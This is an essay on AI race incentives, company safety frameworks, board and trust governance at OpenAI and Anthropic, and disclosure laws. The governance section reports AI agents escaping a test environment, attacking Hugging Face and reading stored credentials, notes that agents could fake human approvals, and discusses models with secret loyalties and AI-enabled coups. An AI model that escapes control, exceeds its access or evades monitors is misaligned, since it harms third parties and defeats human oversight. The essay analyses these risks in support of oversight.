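*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) The paper argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, because the prize may be smaller than it looks, racing makes opponents more likely to race, and there are alternatives. If that is right, part of the problem is that developers have misjudged their situation, and explaining it to them would help. A government with time to negotiate is probably easier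 to persuade than a company whose next funding round depends on having the best model.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers release one AI system after another, so a company that cheats on one release can face retaliation on a later one, and coming second can still be very profitable. Both facts should make real developers less desperate to win. The model also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards its rivals and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, although a company that is behind can have a serious accident too.

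In the model, precautions always slow development. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world at all. This is true of many precautions. An AI agent that deletes its customers' files will not sell, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent that. They have less commercial reason to prevent harm to people other than their customers.

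A developer's incentive to cut safety also depends on who would suffer from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race over many rounds in which careful teams spend more and move more slowly, but only careless teams bear the risk. That assumption fits a product failure that ruins its maker better than it fits an engineered pandemic.

In the 2013 model, a bad enough catastrophe deters everyone, because e measures the loss from a rival's success relative to the loss from a disaster, so doubling the loss from a disaster halves e. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that when coming first brings a sizeable advantage, players race however large the shared catastrophe is. Whether the risk deters developers depends largely on whether one that holds back makes the catastrophe less likely or just lets someone else cause it.

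Hostility also affects when a competitor deploys. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind will use a risky technology before catching up only if the rivals are highly hostile and the state is capable enough.

### "If rivals do not" clauses

Some companies' safety frameworks include provisions about competitors. These frameworks are published plans for how a company will assess severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches certain danger levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its required safeguards in an area if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change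 publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared.

The last condition matters most in a race. If two companies each promise to keep a higher safety standard than the other, they cannot lower each other's standards step by step. But a single reckless company can still lower the standard for the rest. OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This influence is less visible because the framework does not require a special announcement for it, although OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases.

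Anthropic's old policy included a commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The company's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

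An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in different competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor finds a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt just as cheaply, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

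The first of these commitments fits the race model well, since a developer with a large lead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. But neither commitment requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used its clause. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned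 run still on hold. The company did not cite rivals' actions as a reason to relax its own requirements. It said it would revise the framework, so the clause may change.

Anthropic's case is harder to classify. The company gave up a binding promise because of what competitors might do, and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at the company, says earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones, so the old promise was weaker than many readers thought.

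In November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless delayed a frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards and said it might wait longer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delays at both companies are evidence against the bleakest reading of the race model, but only weak evidence, because a company can delay a model by a few weeks without necessarily losing its place in the race. Johnson also interpreted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as suggesting that the company would not let competitors pass it without responding.

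Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also raise standards. He tells recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. In the model, a careful company that attracts better staff gains capability, which offsets some of the speed it loses. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current precautions are badly inadequate and a company could set the same example from second place.

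## Who can say no inside an AI company

A company's promise to delay a dangerous model means little unless someone inside it can enforce the delay against colleagues who want to release the model. The board of directors usually has final authority, because it hires and fires the chief executive. The chief executive makes most other decisions, including what to train and when to release it. Directors work part-time and get most of their information from managers, so a board that might refuse a release needs its own sources.

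Large firms in other industries often use three layers of risk checks, and Jonas Schuett proposed the same for AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023). The people who build the product are responsible for its risks. Separate risk staff set the tests and challenge the results. Internal auditors check whether both groups do their jobs, and they report to the board so that the chief executive cannot suppress their findings.

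In practice the risk staff may only advise. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders decide and can act without waiting for the group's recommendation. If the leaders overrule the group, only the board can stop the release.

### Safety staff at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, foam from the fuel tank had broken a hole in the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers stopped the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended for money and people on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but stayed passive. Worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle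 was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

The investigators recommended a separate engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It would own the safety requirements and decide on every exception to them.

An AI company's risk staff are in much the same position as NASA's if the chief executive sets their budget and can break up their team. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades the company harshly, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, most recently the Preparedness team. The company may still do the same work elsewhere, so this is weak evidence that it does less, but better evidence of who controls the staff. Separation also has a drawback, since risk staff who sit apart from the researchers hear about problems later and may understand them less well. Whistleblower laws protect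 employees who report a danger, but don't let them stop a release.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board was very powerful on paper in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the whole company, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors used their legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

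Staff and investors got Altman's dismissal reversed within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Employees stood to lose money too, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so it could have rebuilt much of the company in-house. Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

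The directors had explained very little, which made it hard to side with them. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not a concern about product safety. The crisis therefore did not test a veto over a dangerous model, but it showed that this board could not uphold a decision that nearly all the staff and the main investor rejected. Holding back one model for a month would probably meet less resistance than dismissing a popular chief executive, because it threatens fewer jobs and fortunes.

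### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. When the deal closed, the foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, so it doesn't depend on its 26% stake.

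State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what the company agreed to in return. Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though the memorandum does not call that power exclusive. The company's board hires and fires the chief executive in the usual way.

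The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the full board. The committee now has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and see the same information as the directors.

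When deciding safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under this rule, a director can't argue that a delay would cost too much money, but can still argue that people would benefit from having the model sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit's latest tax filing had dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission.

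Investors who dislike a delay have few formal options. They cannot appoint directors, and the company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission or sell itself. Before agreeing to either, the foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. Investors can still refuse to put in more money, and they now have more to lose from a delay because the new structure does not cap their profits. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that under the old structure, profits above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit.

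The main weakness is that the foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves, since nine of the eleven also sit on the company's board. Both states required at least two who do not, a condition that Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists, and OpenAI has met that minimum. The two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026. Christiano has publicly criticized OpenAI, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptable.

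The two directors who arrived in July 2026, the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY, joined both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their arrival to a possible share offering in 2027. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) point out that both banks are significant OpenAI customers.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested delays twice and caused others by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but the public doesn't know which models were delayed or how much the delays hurt the company. The committee may have met no resistance because it has not yet held up anything the company badly wanted.

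A harder case came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this beforehand. The committee has authority over development as well as release, but its part-time directors cannot halt something they have not heard about. The campaigners found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company.

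### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Outsiders choose most of its directors through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the number it could elect was to grow over time. The trust's appointees became a majority of the seven-member board in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

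The trust can also remove the directors it elects. Its shares carry no vote on whether to release a model, so it would have to act through those directors, who could order a delay or replace the chief executive. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to go ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to tell the board and the trust first. OpenAI's safety committee can intervene more directly.

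Trustees have less reason than investors to favour a quick release, but they are not completely independent of the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, left the trust to take a job at Anthropic. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management. The four trustees in October 2026 came from global health, national security, central banking and physics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

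Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a failsafe in case the trust worked badly. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Without those details, outsiders could not judge how easily investors might use the failsafe.

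Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, moves much of that power to the founders. Just before the sale completes, a company owned by the seven co-founders will receive one share with 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. That company will elect the directors the trust doesn't elect. The founders can also block any proposal that needs an ordinary stockholder vote, such as a merger. Employees will get shares that vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the final check on the trustees lies with people who work, or have worked, at the company the trustees oversee.

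Public investors will have almost no say. Their shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Their votes matter only if a majority of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' share of the vote is then divided in the same proportions as the public votes. The founders' share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

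Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock in Anthropic, but they also supply it with computing power, as Microsoft did for OpenAI in 2023. Investors could not easily make the company run out of cash in a short dispute, since it had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's figures. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so a long fall in sales or funding would be much more dangerous. Employees could still quit, regardless of who holds the voting shares.

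### What foundation-owned companies show

Charitable foundations have controlled large companies in northern Europe, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for generations. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies kept their managers longer, borrowed less and survived longer than comparable firms. Such an owner should find it easier to accept a costly delay, although keeping managers longer is good only if they are the right ones.

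Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) found that companies did better financially when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers, for example when fewer people served on both sides. This counts against OpenAI's nine shared directors, although profits are a poor measure of safety. OpenAI shares directors to avoid "fragmented governance", and shared directors do at least know what the company is doing.

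Foundations sometimes use their power over the companies they control. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced they would leave after a dispute with the foundation, which held about 77% of the votes. The foundation wanted faster change after commercial setbacks, so even a charitable owner may step in to make a company compete harder. Most foundation-controlled companies are also older and steadier than an AI developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars from outsiders.

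### Requiring several people's consent

All these arrangements are meant to stop a company from being careless. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group, perhaps the leaders of an AI company or a government, could deliberately use advanced AI to seize power over a country. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could defeat them. AI systems that could do the work of those soldiers and officials might obey one leader. Someone might also train models with a secret loyalty, which those models could pass on to the next generation as they help build it. Or a few people might have sole access to AI with unmatched abilities, such as hacking or military planning.

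One proposed safeguard is to require several people's consent for high-stakes uses of a company's own models, such as switching off a model's refusals, giving a secret project a large share of the company's computers, or changing the goals that a new model learns. Armed forces have long applied a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. In an AI company, software could withhold access until three named people approved, and keep a record that no single person could erase.

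The approvers must be independent of each other. Suppose each of three people would wrongly approve 20% of abusive requests. If they judge independently, all three would approve only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the chief executive can pressure all three into approving one abusive request in ten, almost 11% get through. Adding a fourth approver who reports to the same executive would barely help. NASA's safety staff also lacked independence. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a trustee or a foundation director.

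The software also has to be secure against the models. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Not For Private Gain, the agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. If an agent can steal three people's credentials, it can fake their consent, so the approval system has to run where the agents cannot reach it. The rule also has to cover few enough requests that people read each one before approving it.

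Anthropic's founders' share similarly spreads power, since no single founder controls the vote. But the founders know each other well, and two of them, the chief executive and the board's chair, are brother and sister. Shares that protect founders from impatient investors also protect them from investors who think they have too much power. Outside evaluators based at the company could check the record of approvals. Executives would find it harder to get around a government official who was one of the approvers, but this would also give the government some control over the models, and Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as company executives.

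## Publishing safety plans, tests and risk assessments

OpenAI's safety committee has delayed some of the company's models, but outsiders do not know which ones, so they cannot judge whether the delays were long enough. Disclosure laws are meant to help outsiders make such judgments. They leave most safety decisions to AI companies but require them to publish their plans for severe risks, the tests they ran on each model and the results.

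Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to hold back any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus until better safeguards are ready. The company tests a new model, judges that it gives only slight help, and releases it with a transparency report on the tests. A biologist notices from the report that the testers used only written exam questions, which reveal little about whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. A journalist writes about the problem, a hospital chain delays signing a contract, and an official asks whether such a test complies with the framework. For its next model, the company runs a laboratory trial, partly because it expects the same biologist to read the report.

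Much of this depends on people the company does not control. The biologist can find the flaw only if the report describes the questions, and the hospital chain has little leverage unless a rival company tests its own models better. The official needs a framework in which the company makes definite commitments, and the power to act when the company breaks them.

American frontier AI laws follow an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the dilemma behind it, which is that regulating too early may lock in bad policies but waiting too long leaves people exposed. Under a disclosure law, companies design their own precautions, since they know the technology best, and disclose the evidence that supports those precautions. Government bodies check the companies' claims,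 and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules later.

John Bailey takes a similar view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Contributors to the Carnegie report have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives companies' confidential reports, so they know the subject well, but some now have a stake in it.

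### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of them must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must also cover how the company protects its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone who steals them has the model. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

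The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The hospital attack imagined at the start of this reference would probably fall outside the definition, both because a person directed it and because the damage would be too small.

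A company must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

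A company does not have to publish a transparency report for models it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it picks. These summaries, which cover some of the most capable models, are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

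The law does not specify what such a summary should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends disclosing the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. A summary might explain, for instance, whether a model that writes the company's research code can also change the software that monitors it. A spy or a competitor could exploit such details, which is a fair reason to give them to an official first.

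Companies may redact what they need to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Removing a recipe for a pathogen is clearly reasonable, but removing a test score is harder to judge because competitors can also learn from it. The company itself decides what to remove, and the law doesn't require it to send the full version to the state.

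The law also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule covers more than the required documents, so it could apply to a press release.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The sum is small for the biggest companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes. A lawsuit could still hurt a company through bad publicity or the state's demands for internal documents. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and avoid false statements, but the law's penalty section does not cover them.

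According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law now requires only a "disclosure of intentions". That is slightly unfair, because since 2026 a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, rather than only harming its reputation.

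But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risks. The penalty for violating a framework may even encourage vagueness, because a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run ten specific tests.

### New York and the European Union

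New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's law and would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Hochul signed them in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

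New York's required frameworks and transparency reports now match California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, oversees them. Large developers must file an identifying statement with the department before they build, release or run a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Fees from developers will pay for the department's new office. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $1,000 a day for failing to file.

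The department can also write binding rules, which may matter more than the larger fines. It could, for example, specify how much detail a summary of test results needs. In California, only the legislature can change the law's definitions, because legislators removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust which developers the law covers. New York can therefore correct a weak disclosure rule much faster than California can, if the department hires people who understand AI. Illinois has passed a similar law that adds audits. Congress could override all three laws, and California's expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

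The European Union relies more on officials to read what companies disclose. Its AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with models above the 10^25 threshold must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and keep the models secure. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

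A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a safety framework and a report on each of its most advanced models, and sends both to the European Commission's AI Office. It only has to publish summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore see test results that readers in California never will, and the public has to trust those officials to notice problems and act on them.

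The Commission gained the power to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Any judgement of the European rules at the end of 2026 would be based on less than five months of enforcement powers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that it was too early to assess in detail how the European or Californian rules would affect companies' conduct or the risks.

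### What companies have disclosed so far

The most detailed evidence concerns how companies change their safety frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of frameworks from the twelve developers that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Seven had revised theirs. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, promise by promise, and checked whether readers would have learned of each change from the company's own explanation.

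For eight of the pairs, the company had published some explanation of the changes. These pairs contained 392 material changes, and for 64% of them the explanation did not tell readers what had changed and in which direction. Even if a mention of the general subject is counted as enough, the explanations missed 30%. The other four pairs came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had published no explanation.

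Of the 306 changes to existing promises, 75% weakened a promise, removed it or moved it into another document. Companies gave no explanation for 70% of the weakened promises, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. The next version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI's framework had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned the cut. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

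A weaker text does not necessarily mean weaker precautions. A company may drop a promise to run a test because the test turned out to be useless. Language models also did most of the coding in Zhu's study, and no second person coded the changes independently. When Zhu tried other models, the figures changed by a few points and the main findings held. The study does not show that companies meant to hide anything. People who write a list of changes tend to describe the themes they had in mind, and may be prouder of what they added.

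California's law did not visibly reduce the rate of unexplained changes, which was 60% in revisions before January 2026 and 67% in those after, although with only eight pairs the difference means little. The law requires a company to justify a change, but a few paragraphs about its general reasons are enough. Signatories to the European code agree to report how and why a framework changed, and to give the AI Office each update within five business days, but a general description is enough there too. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. This would take almost no work, because they already know what they edited.

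Outsiders can sometimes catch a broken promise by comparing two public documents. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with its latest models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. The group needed no inside knowledge to make this complaint, but it cannot sue over it or demand the missing assessments, so it has to persuade the attorney general to act.

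The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face described earlier. He subpoenaed the company in late September, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that the department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance. Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive statements about safety.

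No court has yet decided whether any of this is true. The case suggests that California will take a large developer to court over what it tells the public about safety. But it followed an attack on a real company, and that attack would have attracted the state's attention even without a transparency report. A better test of disclosure would be a case in which someone read a report, found it inadequate and forced a change before any harm occurred.

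The broadest measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere check how many of 100 kinds of information a company discloses about its leading model. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the latest edition. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. A longer Stanford HAI article with the same title notes that these two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

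*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) predates the start of California's law, so it shows what companies did when disclosure was mostly voluntary. Five of the largest companies, all members of the same industry body, ranked in the middle. The index suggests that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking will lead the worst performers to disclose more and then have little further effect. The index also counts disclosures regardless of their content, so a company could earn points for clearly describing a dangerous model.

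Based on figures in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. A bank that builds a model into its own products may have to answer to regulators for it, which gives it a reason to demand documents, and it has the bargaining power to get them. The difference is only weak evidence, because there are just four such companies and one of them scored 95.

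Smaller publishers have so far responded to the EU AI Act mostly with short statements. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 model descriptions on Hugging Face that mentioned the Act. Of these, 1,128 mainly contained brief statements about who is responsible for complying, with little on how to comply. The study covered only English text, and a publisher can comply without naming the Act, so it does not measure how many publishers break the law.

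Disclosure can also expose a company to lawsuits. A separate California law on training data caps the fine at $2,500 per violation, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds no clear way to enforce the law. A company that lists the books it trained on may invite a copyright suit worth far more, so a rational company would pay the fine instead. Honest reports about dangerous capabilities carry a similar risk, since a victim's lawyer could later use them to prove that the company knew of the danger.

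### Restaurants, mines and heart surgeons

Governments have required disclosure in many industries for decades, and some researchers have measured its effect on safety. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C, which restaurants post at the entrance. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and estimated that the grades cut admissions by about 20%. Customers appeared to pay attention to the grades, since revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C.

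The restaurant study was a standard example of successful disclosure until Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader rechecked it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The effect on illness disappeared when they used more complete records and better methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so hospital admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high and then fell as the outbreak ended. They ran the same analysis on neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent effect.

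The reanalysis examined only illness, so customers may still have preferred restaurants with an A. Inspection scores also rose, but that is weak evidence of cleaner kitchens. A score of 90 earned an A and 89 a B, so once the grade affected a restaurant's income, inspectors had a reason to raise an 89 to a 90. The grades were about as easy to read and act on as any disclosure could be. If they did little for health, it is most likely because an occasional inspection is a poor measure of the risk of food poisoning on an ordinary evening.

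The evidence from mining is better. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, and Congress then required companies that report to the US financial regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look these records up on a government website. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, 2017) compared mines owned by companies subject to the new requirement with other mines, before and after the change.

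At the affected mines, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines slowed down to take more care. Companies might have under-reported some injuries, but federal inspectors write the citations, so companies could not under-report those. The comparison is imperfect because mines owned by publicly traded companies may respond differently from others to a disaster in the news.

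Congress required companies to put already public facts in front of investors. Managers had to sign a document that shareholders and analysts read, and companies had to give a separate notice within days of an order to stop work because of imminent danger. AI companies are starting to address the same readers, now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Those shareholders will have little say in the company, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. However, investors care about catastrophic risk mainly to the extent that the company would have to pay for the damage.

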